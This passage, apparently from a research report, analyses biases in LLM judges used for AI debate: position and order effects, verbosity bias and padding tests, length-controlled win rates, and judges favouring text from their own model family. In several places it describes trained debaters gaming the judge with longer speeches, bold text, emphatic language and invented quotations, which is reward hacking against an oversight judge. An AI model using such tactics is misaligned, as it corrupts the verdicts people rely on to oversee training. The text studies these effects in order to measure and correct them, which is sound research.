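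### What to do with contests that flip

Some experimenters may be tempted to drop every contest in which the two orders disagree. Whether this helps depends on why they disagree.

In the simple model with f = 0.15, flips happen equally often whoever deserves to win, so dropping them restores the true win rate of 60%. In the log-odds model, where each reading involves some chance, dropping flips cancels the position preference but exaggerates the gap between the players. A player with a 60% chance of winning on content alone wins 69% of the contests in which both orders agree, because requiring two wins out of two squares the odds, from 1.5 to 2.25.

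Counting a flipped contest as half a win for each player is safer, because in these models it can shrink a gap but not inflate it. Reporting the flip rate with the result gives readers some idea of how much the gap may have shrunk.

### Contests that cannot be swapped

When debaters take turns, as in the original rules, each statement may reply to the one before, so reversing the transcript makes no sense. In the holiday example, reversing it would put Bob's point about expedited passports before Alice's first mention of passports.

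Swapping the speaking order requires a new debate, in which both players may argue differently. Suppose Alice wins 55% of debates when she speaks last and 40% when Bob does. Her average of 47.5% is a fair measure of how she compares with Bob under this judge. The 15-point difference is harder to interpret because it combines the judge's preference for the last word with the real value of an unanswered reply. Debaters might also learn to save a weak but impressive claim for the end, when nobody can challenge it.

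Swapping the order is even harder when the judge takes part. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), Debater A speaks first in each of three rounds, then Debater B, and then the human judge may question either of them. The judge's questions affect what the debaters say next, so testing the other order requires a new debate. It also requires a new judge, because the first one would remember the earlier debate. Experimenters can give the two orders to different people, but the comparison then includes differences between those people.

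Solver-critic games have no swapped version. In Kenton and colleagues' standard debate, Bob's critique always follows Alice's solution, and printing the critique first wouldn't make Bob the solver. If a judge sided with whoever wrote last in 15% of contests and was otherwise perfect, Alice's peak accuracy of 74.7% would appear as a win rate of 63.5%. The runs in which Alice wrote a rebuttal gave her the last word, but they also gave the judge new arguments, so they don't isolate the effect of writing last.

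The experimenter can still rank two checkpoints of Alice if they face the same Bob, although this judge would shrink a 5-point gap to 4.25. To compare two different models, the experimenter can have them take turns as solver and critic. Averaging over both roles cancels the judge's lean, but the average doesn't show whether a model wins by solving well or by criticising well. With an answer key, the experimenter can instead measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity without swapping roles.

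The verifier in a prover-verifier game usually reads only one solution, so the order of the players isn't an issue. The wording of the question may still matter. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to name the loser of a debate instead of the winner, its agreement with the audience fell from 82% to 38%, worse than guessing. GPT-4's agreement fell only from 84% to 81%. Asking a verifier both whether a solution is right and whether it is wrong would be an easy way to check for the same problem.

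### When Opposition wins 71.7%

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, had ten models debate six policy motions, such as whether to limit individual shareholdings in large social media platforms. They wrote the motions to give both sides a fair case, and each model argued for the motion (Proposition) about as often as against it (Opposition). A panel of six language-model judges, whose verdicts often differed, awarded Opposition 43 of the 60 debates, or 71.7%. If both sides were equally likely to win, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur about one time in a thousand.

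Prasad and Nguyen call this bias unexplained. Each side wrote its speech without seeing the opponent's speech from that round, so Opposition had no extra chance to reply. But the judges' instructions list Proposition's speech first and Opposition's second in every round. If the transcripts followed that order, Opposition always came second and had the last speech on the page. In that case, the 71.7% can't be divided among the effects of arguing for Opposition, coming second in each round and having the last speech.

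The debate.org results make order a plausible cause. GPT-3.5 favoured the side that spoke last in those debates, and once the labels and positions were shuffled it leaned towards Pro, the opposite of what happened here. The motions may also have been less balanced than they looked. Most of them propose a specific change, and attacking a detailed proposal may be easier than defending one. Presenting the same 60 debates with Opposition first would have helped to test whether order was the cause, and the debaters would not have had to write anything new.

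A role bias this large can affect rankings even when the schedule is almost balanced. One model argued for Opposition in seven of its 13 debates, and another in five of its 11. If every model were equally skilled and Opposition always had a 71.7% chance of winning, these two would have expected win rates of 51.7% and 48.0%, a difference due entirely to the schedule.

### Using self-play to test the judge

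Two copies of the same model are equally skilled, so if their roles are also interchangeable, each role should win 50% of contests. A clear departure from 50% must come from the roles or the judge. This test needs no answer key or human labels, so researchers can run it on any symmetric debate before the real comparison begins.

Wins have to be counted by role, because the two copies' average win rate is 50% even if the judge picks Debater A every time. With the judge from the earlier example, who sides with first place in 15% of contests, the debater in first place would win 57.5% of the time. Over 291 contests, chance typically moves this figure by about 3 points, so the bias would probably be detectable.

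Roles are interchangeable only if they differ in nothing but label and order. When one debater defends the correct answer, it should win more often, so the correct answer must appear equally often in each position. When one debater argues for a motion and the other against it, the motion itself may favour a side. Copies of the model must then argue both sides in both positions to let the experimenter separate the judge's preference for a position from its preference for a side.

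Prasad and Nguyen had each of their ten models debate itself to study the debaters' confidence. On average, the models put their chance of winning at 64% before the debate and 75% by the end. Prasad and Nguyen compare these figures with 50%, which is the correct average over the two sides, so the models were overconfident as a group. But the correct figure for each side may differ from 50%. If the panel's lean carried over to self-play, a debater on the Opposition side could reasonably expect to win about 72% of the time. The panel judged only the debates between different models, so nobody knows whether it would have favoured Opposition between identical ones.

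Passing the test with a result of 50% is weaker evidence than failing it. Two preferences can cancel each other, as the label and side effects partly did on debate.org, and changing one feature at a time reveals them. A judge that picks winners at random also passes, as does one that rewards length, because two copies of the same model tend to write about the same amount.

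## Verbosity bias and limits on length

A judge's preference for longer arguments doesn't show up in self-play, but it matters when one player writes more than the other. Swapping the order of the arguments can't remove this bias, because the longer argument is still longer in either position.

Verbosity bias is a preference for the longer argument even when the extra words add nothing that should affect the verdict. *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks* (Wei, He and colleagues, 2024) defines it as a systematic preference for longer responses even when shorter ones are of similar quality. Similar quality is hard to ensure in practice because longer arguments often contain more evidence. In the debates over hidden stories, the judge can't read the story, so a debater who quotes a second relevant passage gives the judge new information.

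Debaters can learn to use length in this way. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than at the start of training, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 points. A model trained to persuade the judge without an opponent became repetitive. By the end of training, 98% of what it quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first, and the judge became no more accurate.

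Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from information by having GPT-4 compare its own ordinary answers with altered versions. GPT-4 preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones, and ordinary answers to concise ones. But it preferred an ordinary answer to the same answer pasted three times, or to one full of broad, unrelated detail. Hu and colleagues conclude that long answers win mainly because they carry more information. The judge may still give too much credit for true but irrelevant information, which matters in a debate over a single answer.

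### A tournament of word counts

In early experiments, Khan and colleagues found that debaters that revised their arguments after criticism won more often, but the revised arguments were also much longer. The researchers couldn't tell whether the revisions had made the arguments better or the judge simply favored longer ones.

Khan and colleagues ran a separate tournament on 291 questions to find out how much length mattered. Its six players were built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo and were asked for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words. Elo ratings rose with the word count, which Khan and colleagues took as a sign of verbosity bias in the judge. The tournament alone can't establish that, because a debater with 300 words can also quote more of the story and answer more of its opponent's points. But it shows that length can affect ratings, so the higher win rate of the revised arguments was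 weak evidence that revision had improved them.

A preference for longer arguments is more clearly an error when the longer argument supports a wrong answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026), one adversarial agent tried to mislead a group of language models. On most tasks, the group's accuracy fell steadily as the adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. The longer versions may also have contained more persuasive reasons, but they led the group away from the correct answer.

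### Two equal debaters, one longer

Suppose Carol and Dan are equally good debaters, so each wins half of their contests under the reference verdict. Carol makes the same points as Dan but always uses more words. The judge picks the longer argument regardless of its content in 10% of contests and follows the reference verdict in the rest.

Out of 100 contests, Carol wins all 10 that the judge decides on length and half of the other 90. Her measured win rate is 55%, which is a lead of 35 Elo points over an equally skilled opponent. On 291 questions, she would win about 15 more than she deserves. She still wins 55% if the debaters swap places or answers, because she still writes more.

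The measured win rate is v + (1 − v)θ, as it is for a player who always comes first, but v is now the share of contests that the judge decides on length alone. With v = 10%, a debater who should win 45% of contests would win 50.5% and appear slightly ahead.

Actual judges probably rely on length most when the arguments are close. *AudioJudge* (2025) tested models as judges of spoken answers and found that all of them favoured the longer of two equally rated answers. The ranking of the competing systems was still reliable because equally rated pairs made up only about 20% of the data and the bias didn't favour any particular system. Neither condition is safe to assume late in training, when successive checkpoints are close in skill and one may consistently write more than the other.

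### Padding tests

A padding test adds words without adding content and checks whether the verdict moves towards the padded side, so it needs no answer key. Yang and colleagues padded the LLMBar answer pairs with a fixed, innocuous string. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the weakest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. Like the flip rate, verbosity bias was lower for the stronger judges but did not disappear.

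A fixed string clearly adds no information, but a judge that ignores it may still reward fluent repetition. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) prompts a model to pad answers with relevant but redundant sentences. This padding is closer to what a debater would write, but it may make the answer clearer or more tedious, and either change is a legitimate reason for the judge to change its verdict.

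*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) combined two tests to separate a preference for length from a preference for completeness. In the first, judges compared 50 answers with expanded versions that were about 2.8 times as long but added no new facts. The bias score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, with ties allowed. In the second, judges compared 25 full answers with copies cut to about 40% of their length, so the longer answer was better.

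All five judges recognised the complete answer in at least 88% of the second set. Their scores on the expanded answers varied widely: Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With 50 pairs, chance can typically move a score by up to 0.14, so the two negative scores are weak evidence of a preference for brevity. The two highest scores are much too large to be due to chance.

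There is stronger evidence that some judges favour brevity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models, which score answers during training, on grade-school mathematics. A rewriting prompt made solutions two to three times longer without changing the answer. The table shows how often each model preferred the correct solution to an incorrect one.

| Reward model | Correct solution is concise | Correct solution is verbose |
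|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Only DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was verbose. A blanket length penalty would make the other four lean further towards short answers, so experimenters need to test the specific judge they use.

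Even a well-made padding test doesn't measure how much of Carol's lead comes from length. Her extra words may not resemble the test's padding, and most of these tests compare single answers, with no opponent to point out empty passages. A more direct check would be to have a model shorten Carol's arguments to the length of Dan's and have the judge read the debates again. If her lead disappears, length is a likely explanation, provided the cuts removed nothing of substance.

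### Adjusting the win rate for length

Another approach is to correct the result for length without changing the arguments. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known version, for a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. Before this correction, the benchmark was easy to manipulate. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when prompted to be concise, and 64.3% when prompted to give as much detail as possible.

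Their correction fits a formula to the verdicts:

log-odds of a win = difference between models + φ × tanh(d/s) + effect of the instruction

Here d is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the first. Setting d to zero estimates what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

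*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) adds relative length to a Bradley–Terry model, which, like Elo, predicts results from differences in strength. A debate experimenter could add a similar length term to the rating formula and estimate it along with the players' ratings.

To see what the adjustment does, suppose Carol writes more than Dan in only 80% of their contests and the judge is the same as before.

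| | Contests | Carol's wins | Carol's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol writes more | 800 | 440 | 55% |
| Dan writes more | 200 | 90 | 45% |
| Total | 1,000 | 530 | 53% |

Giving the first two rows equal weight yields 50%, which is the true win rate. This works because each debater sometimes writes more than the other. If Carol always wrote more, the second row would be empty, and the verdicts alone couldn't separate the effect of her skill from the effect of her length. A regression would still produce an estimate, but it would depend on the assumed shape of the length effect. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids assuming a shape by grouping length differences into bins and smoothing across them, though this still requires data in the bins.

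The more serious objection is that the adjustment can remove a true effect. Suppose that whoever writes more does so because they found another relevant quotation, and that the reference verdict agrees with the judge in all 1,000 contests. The table would be the same, but Carol's true win rate would be 53%, and the adjusted figure of 50% would be wrong. Someone who has only the judge's verdicts and the word counts can't tell this case from the one in which she merely padded her arguments.

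Dubois and colleagues found that asking an older version of GPT-4 for detail instead of brevity raised its win rate by 14 points before their length correction and by 12 points after it. Either the correction missed most of the bias for that model, or the model's detailed answers really were better.

*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) describes an intervention that itself changed output length. Suppressing features linked to empathy inside a language model lowered a GPT-4o judge's score for one kind of empathy by 0.40. After adjustment for length, the drop was 0.13 and no longer distinguishable from zero. A separate classifier that didn't reward length still recorded a drop, so the judge's adjusted score alone would have been weak evidence that the suppression had no effect.

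Reference labels can help separate the two explanations. *Play Favorites* (2025) includes human scores in its regression and fits a length term for each judge, which measures how much more the judge rewards length than people do. This approach assumes that people reward length only when it makes an answer better. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) estimated that verbosity moved human verdicts by 11.1 points. However, the effect was not statistically significant, and the verbose side had also gained a supporting reason.

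An experimenter can avoid the formula by comparing only arguments of equal length, but few pairs may qualify. When *reWordBench* (2025) kept only pairs of responses within 3 tokens of each other, 100 to 250 remained. With that few pairs, chance typically moves a win rate by 3 to 5 points. Hu and colleagues avoid this shortage by preparing baseline answers of several lengths and choosing one that matches the length of the answer under test.

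Telling the judge to ignore length is much easier and may partly work. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), judges with this instruction slightly preferred shorter interviews overall, but they still favoured interviews with longer individual utterances. In a debate, that would mean favouring longer speeches.

### Why training makes the error grow

In a tournament between fixed models, differences in length come from how each model already writes, but during training, models learn to use length to win. If padding turns an even contest into a 55% win rate, the reward reinforces whatever produced the padding, and the next round of training starts from longer arguments.

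Padding is also easier to learn than good reasoning, because the same trick works on every question. Kenton and colleagues found that rewards from a language-model judge carried over to new problems better than rewards from an answer checker. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

Even without training, selecting the most persuasive of several drafts has a similar effect. Suppose a debater writes 16 equally good drafts whose lengths follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 words. A selector that breaks ties in favor of the longest draft will pick one that is on average 44 words longer than the debater's usual argument. With 32 drafts, the difference is about 52 words.

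In the assigned-answer format, self-play win rates don't reveal growth in argument length because both copies' arguments get longer together. In cross-play, the later checkpoint beats the earlier one, just as it would if it had learned to argue better. Plotting argument length beside the win rates would at least show that both had risen together.

Measured gains from preference training also reflect both quality and length. Hu and colleagues compared three sizes of the Tülu 2 model before and after preference training. The training raised win rates, but by less when the two answers being compared were similar in length. On Dubois and colleagues' leaderboard, the models that fell furthest in rank after the correction for length were open models trained on human preferences.

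A player can also learn to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues tested an attack that cut a model's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to brevity, so adjustment raised the win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting how much the regression could attribute to length lowered the adjusted rate to 12.2%. An adjustment that works on a fixed set of answers could therefore be exploited if it were part of the reward.

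In preliminary runs without a word limit, Kenton and colleagues found that Bob's critiques became much longer and that he won on almost every problem. If Alice was right about two-thirds of the time, as she was at the start of the main runs, the judge must have rejected most of her correct solutions. Its sensitivity and discrimination would both have been close to zero. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to verbosity bias, but a longer critique also has room for more objections, and the number of objections may have swayed the judge.

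### Word limits

A word limit removes most of the reward for padding before a player can learn to pad. Kenton and colleagues found similar training curves and peak accuracy with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words. At 150 words, Bob sometimes dominated again, using bold text and emphatic language, but Alice's accuracy stayed stable. They reported no limit above 150 words that worked, and they expect debate training to end in judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

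The penalty for exceeding the limit works only if it outweighs the bias. If 50 extra words win Bob another 5% of the judge's votes, he gains 0.001 in reward per word, so he still benefits from writing more if the penalty per word is smaller than that.

Khan and colleagues asked debaters for 100 words but allowed 70 to 150 because models missed the target. Claude sometimes wrote 70 words too many. One debater can still write twice as much as another within that range, so a model that habitually overshoots may keep a small advantage. Word limits are still used in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, whose prompt also forbids closing summaries, an obvious place for padding.

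A word limit does not stop debaters from impressing the judge in other ways. Soumik found that all five judges preferred answers formatted with headings, lists and similar markup to plain prose with the same content, with scores from +0.10 to +0.76. Four of the five had a stronger preference for formatting than for length or brevity. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, Bob began using bold text and capitals and inventing quotations.

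The limit may also exclude a good argument. If a subtle error takes 250 words to explain, a critic with 150 can only assert that it exists, and a sensible judge may accept the wrong solution. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A limit therefore improves the judge's discrimination only if it removes more padding than evidence. An experimenter with an answer key can test this by measuring the judge's sensitivity and specificity at several limits.

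Limiting the solver can do more harm than limiting the critic. Kenton and colleagues had Alice write numbered steps, each with a character limit, in the version without Bob. Her accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and eventually fell faster. They suspect that the format took effort away from the mathematics. They set no word limit on her solution in the main debate runs.

A length limit also changes the game whose equilibrium the experimenter measures. Even if Bob can't improve on his 100-word critiques, Alice may still be vulnerable to a 400-word critique. This matters less when the critic exists only to train the solver, because the limit is then one of the training rules, and the solver's accuracy is the better test of whether those rules work. It matters more when the experimenter claims that no critic could expose a flaw in Alice's solution, because a search among short critiques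 covers only some of the possible objections.

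## Self-preference and kinship between judge and player

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own text, or a related model's, by more than the text's quality justifies. A word limit does not prevent a judge from favouring a player because they are the same model or closely related. The definition takes quality into account because a good model that prefers its own work is often right. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, had models compare pairs of solutions to mathematics problems. In pairs with exactly one correct solution, Qwen2.5-72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own.

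### Recognition and familiarity

One proposed cause of self-preference is that judges recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked models which of two news summaries they had written. GPT-4 answered correctly 73.5% of the time. Training on 500 examples raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 above 90%, and self-preference increased as recognition improved. The correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, as Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge.

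The other proposed cause is familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity: the easier a text is for a model to predict, the lower its perplexity. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka and Takahashi (2024) found that models rated low-perplexity text more highly than people did, whether or not the models had written it. If this is the cause, a judge would favour text from related models simply because it is easier for the judge to predict.

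Newer evidence fits the familiarity explanation better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer doctors' questions and rank all eight answers. Self-preference was slightly weaker when the judges saw which model wrote each answer, so it didn't depend on being told. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, measured predictability directly and found that judges had a perplexity of about 2 on text from their own model family and about 4 on text from other families. Adjusting for this difference cut the measured family preference by 61%.

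Perplexity is only part of the explanation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, had judges compare answers in different languages and found that perplexity correlated only weakly with the verdicts, at about −0.3 to −0.4. The judge they examined still favoured English when perplexity was equal.

### Why self-play is protected

When two copies of one model debate, the judge finds both equally familiar. Khan and colleagues therefore say that self-preference is not an issue in their self-play debates. Let δ be the log-odds that player A wins on merit, and let b_A and b_B be the judge's lean towards each player's text. Then

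log-odds that A wins = δ + b_A − b_B.

When the two players are identical copies, b_A and b_B are equal and cancel. In cross-play between model families, one player may belong to the judge's family while the other does not. If b_A exceeds b_B by 0.3, player A wins 57% of contests against an equally good opponent.

Contests between checkpoints of one model fall between these cases. The two players start out almost identical, but training changes how they write, and the later checkpoint's text may become more predictable to the judge. Kenton and colleagues' judge belongs to the same Gemini 2.5 family as the model they trained. When Bob plays, both players come from the judge's family. The baseline has only Alice, so a bias towards her text would make the judge accept more of her solutions, whether or not they are correct.

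Self-play doesn't protect against a judge that shares a debater's mistake. When Qwen2.5-72B chose between its own wrong solution to a mathematics problem and another model's correct one, it chose its own 86% of the time. As the judge of a self-play debate, it might side with whichever copy defends the answer it would have given. If the copies then swapped answers and debated again, they would still win equally often on average, but the judge's accuracy would fall.

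### Eight points with several explanations

Suppose models A and B both debate and both judge. Judge A rules for player A in 58% of its debates against player B, and judge B does so in 50%. Each row of the table describes a way these figures could arise.

| Explanation | A's true win rate | Judge A's error | Judge B's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A favours itself | 50% | +8 | 0 |
| Judge B favours itself | 58% | 0 | −8 |
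| Both favour themselves | 54% | +4 | −4 |
| Neither does, but judge B guesses | 58% | 0 | −8 |

Panickssery and colleagues count it as evidence of self-preference, without needing human labels, when the scores two models give themselves add up to more than 100%. Here the scores add up to 108%, but in the last row neither judge favours either player, and the excess comes from judge B's poor judging. Poor judging couldn't explain the excess if judge A had given a player 54% and judge B had given the same player 46%, because errors that treat both players alike can shrink a lead but can't reverse it.

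A third, unrelated judge helps locate the error. If it gives player A 57%, the error is probably judge B's. Judge B could still be either biased or unskilled, and an answer key can help distinguish the two. The experimenter can use it to measure judge B's accuracy on contests between two unrelated players. If judge B is accurate there but often accepts player B's wrong answers, and other judges don't, self-preference is the likelier explanation.

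In *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-72B gave itself 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, and Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. Three unrelated judges together gave Qwen 54.5%, which suggests that Qwen underrated itself by 2.2 points and Llama overrated itself by 4.5. Comparing only the two models' own judgments would have suggested instead that Qwen slightly favored itself. With 500 questions, chance typically moves each figure by about 2 points, so the example illustrates the risk of that comparison better than it measures either model's bias. The unrelated judges are also an imperfect reference, since they agreed with human annotators on 74% of pairs in a separate check of 100.

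### Crossing every judge with every player

A crossed design, in which every judge rates every player, extends this comparison to many models. Awuni and colleagues write the share of comparisons that judge j awards to player c as

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc.

Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general leniency, b_c is the player's strength, and γ_jc is any effect specific to that pairing, including kinship. Leniency cancels out when the judge must pick one of two players, but not when a verifier scores one solution at a time, and it can be large. In *Re-Search* (2026), which used a two-player questioning game, judges favoured players from their own family by 0.17 to 0.33 points, while one judge rated every player about 1.2 points higher than the other judges did.

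Comparing a judge's score for its own family with its scores for other families mixes the judge's family preference, γ, with the player's strength, b, so a judge related to a strong player looks biased. In Awuni and colleagues' data, this statistic had a correlation of 0.95 with player strength. Comparing different judges' scores for the same player removes b.

Awuni and colleagues analyzed 9,312 verdicts on answers from four families of open models. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders. The answers from a judge's own family came from a model of a different size, so no judge evaluated its own answers.

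| Family | Share from its own judge | Average share from the other three judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The average lift is 6.7 points. Adjusting for human verdicts on a subset of the pairs barely changed the effect, although the two annotators agreed on only two-thirds of the items they labelled.

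Even this comparison doesn't fully separate favouritism from skill at judging. An unskilled judge pulls every score towards 50%, which would help a weak family such as Yi, and an unusually skilled judge would help a strong one such as Qwen. Neither effect explains why Gemma scores below 50% with the other judges but above 50% with its own. Gemma's judge reversed 79% of its verdicts when the order changed, and pairs with reversed verdicts count as ties, so its real preference may be larger than the table shows.

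Ansari and colleagues applied the same logic to much newer models. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher out of eight than the other seven judges did, or about 17 percentage points of win rate against the other answers. The gap varied widely between judges. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own answers above 89.5% of their rivals, while the other judges' rankings imply a win rate of about 48%. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own above 99.4%, but the other judges also ranked it first, with an implied win rate of about 86%. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so the other judges' consensus is the only reference.

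A win rate alone can hide or exaggerate self-preference. Qwen 3.8 27B gave its own answers a win rate of only 18.8%, but even that was slightly more than they deserved. *HumorRank* (2026) describes a pilot in which GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each picked their own jokes as winners in 87.5% of those jokes' contests. This led to a switch to Llama and Qwen judges, partly because neither ranked its own family near the top. But a low rank doesn't rule out favouritism, because a judge can overrate a weak model from its own family and still rank it near the bottom.

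### Estimates that disagree

Other controls for quality give smaller effects, or effects in the opposite direction. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, used pairs of answers that two outside models had scored as about equally good. They counted how often a judge chose its own answer in both orders. As a baseline, they subtracted how often it consistently chose a given answer when both came from other models. Of 20 models, eight favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed little bias either way. LongCat-Flash was 31 points above its baseline and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 23 points below. Some of this spread may come from the two outside models, whose biases could affect which answers counted as equal.

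In tournaments, too, some models score themselves higher than other judges do, and others score themselves lower. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UDA*, found that ten models' scores for themselves ranged from 38% below the other judges' average to 90% above it. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) subtracted human ratings of the same answers from the judges' scores and found no significant preference for the judge's own model family, with effects of at most 0.035 standard deviations.

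Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give a reason to doubt many of the larger estimates. A model that gets a question wrong may also be unable to grade it, and will then pick wrong answers whoever wrote them. As a baseline, they replaced the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. On MATH-500, Gemma-2-27B voted for its own wrong solutions with an average probability of 42.7%, only 1.4 points higher than for other models' wrong solutions. Across their experiments, this baseline accounted for 89.6% of measured self-preference.

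The remainder was larger for some strong models. For Qwen2.5-72B it was 19 points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 20 points on MATH-500, though the MATH-500 figure comes from only 20 problems. In debate, the judge is usually weaker than the players and often can't answer the question itself. Many of its errors will therefore look like favouritism until the experimenter checks whether it would also have accepted an unrelated model's wrong answer.

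Asking the judge to reason first may not help. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced judges' preference for their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects, including increases for some Qwen models. Rewriting both answers in a common style looks more promising. In *Beyond the Surface*, it cut the excess score Llama-3.1-8B gave itself from 18.7 points to 7.2. A debate experimenter could have a third model paraphrase both sides, as long as it kept quotations and the substance of the arguments unchanged.

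### Kinship in debates

All these estimates come from single answers, with no opponent to point out flaws. There is less evidence from debates. Khan and colleagues had three models judge the tournament's matches: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. Some of the 20 players changed rank depending on the judge, but there was no clear sign that judges gave higher ranks to players built on their own model.

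Rankings can fail to reveal a judge's self-preference. A 6.7-percentage-point lift in win rate in an even contest is worth about 47 Elo points. The best-of-16 version of GPT-4-Turbo was 62 Elo points ahead of the best-of-4 version of Claude 2.1, so a lift of that size could leave their order unchanged.

A replication on grade-school mathematics problems, with two Llama models and two GPT models judging seven debaters, found more of a pattern. The table shows each debater's Elo rank (1 is best), averaged across the two judges in each family.

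| Debater | Llama judges | GPT judges |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 2 | 5.5 |
| Llama2-7B | 4.5 | 7 |
| Llama3-8B | 5.5 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 7 | 5.5 |

Four of the five debaters ranked higher with their own family's judges, and Llama3-8B ranked lower. GPT-4o placed itself only fifth, but both Llama judges placed it last. With only four judges, these results at best suggest that judges favor their own family. The two GPT judges produced nearly the same ranking, perhaps because they were similarly skilled.

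### Arguments selected to suit the judge

A player can also be related to the judge through the model that selects its arguments. In Khan and colleagues' tournament, GPT-4-Turbo was both the main judge and the preference model that chose among a debater's drafts.

Suppose a draft's appeal to the judge is the sum of its quality and its fit with the judge's taste, which vary independently and by the same amount. If one player picks the best of 16 drafts with a copy of the judge, quality and fit both rise by about 1.25 standard deviations. If another player uses a selector that judges quality equally well but has unrelated tastes, quality rises just as much and fit doesn't change. The two players are equally good under the reference verdict, but the judge will prefer the first, even if neither player is related to the judge.

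When Khan and colleagues replaced the selector with GPT-4-Base and kept GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the judge's accuracy fell and became less closely linked to debater skill. They attribute this to the two models' different preferences. However, they reused the skill ratings from the original tournament, even though the new selector may have changed how skilled the debaters were. GPT-4-Base also had a strong position bias, so it may simply have been a worse selector.

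The match between selector and judge doesn't explain the main result, because accuracy also rose with debater skill when Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged debates whose arguments GPT-4-Turbo had selected. But a cross-play win rate can favour the player whose selector resembles the judge. Giving both players the same selector removes that advantage, and using a judge unrelated to either selector can show how much of a player's lead depended on it.

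## Estimating exploitability from noisy verdicts

A player that uses a copy of the judge to choose among its drafts is searching for arguments that this judge rewards. To measure exploitability, an experimenter deliberately runs the same kind of search, freezing one player and looking for the opponent that wins most often against it.

### A maximum over replies

Let W(A, B) be the share of contests that the judge awards to Bob when Alice follows strategy A and Bob follows strategy B. Alice's exploitability gap is

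gap = max W(A, B′) − W(A, B),

where the maximum runs over every strategy B′ that Bob could adopt. In the invented debate he had only two attacks, so he could try both.

A language model has far more replies to choose from. A 100-word critique is about 130 tokens long, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^611 strings of that length. Timbers and colleagues call an exact best response intractable even in Go, which has about 10^170 decision points. If Bob reads Alice's solution before he writes, he can search for the best critique of each solution separately, but each search is still intractable. The rules of Go also determine the winner, whereas the value of a critique is a probability that the experimenter must estimate from the judge's votes.

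Experimenters therefore search a much smaller set of opponents.

| Substitute for the best reply | Where the opponents come from | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training against a frozen player | Reinforcement learning with only one player still learning | Strategies that training never stumbles on |
| Best of N samples | N arguments from an existing model, ranked by the judge | Arguments that the model rarely writes |
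| Cross-play between checkpoints | Saved stages of the same training run | Anything that the run never learned |

### A weak search understates the gap

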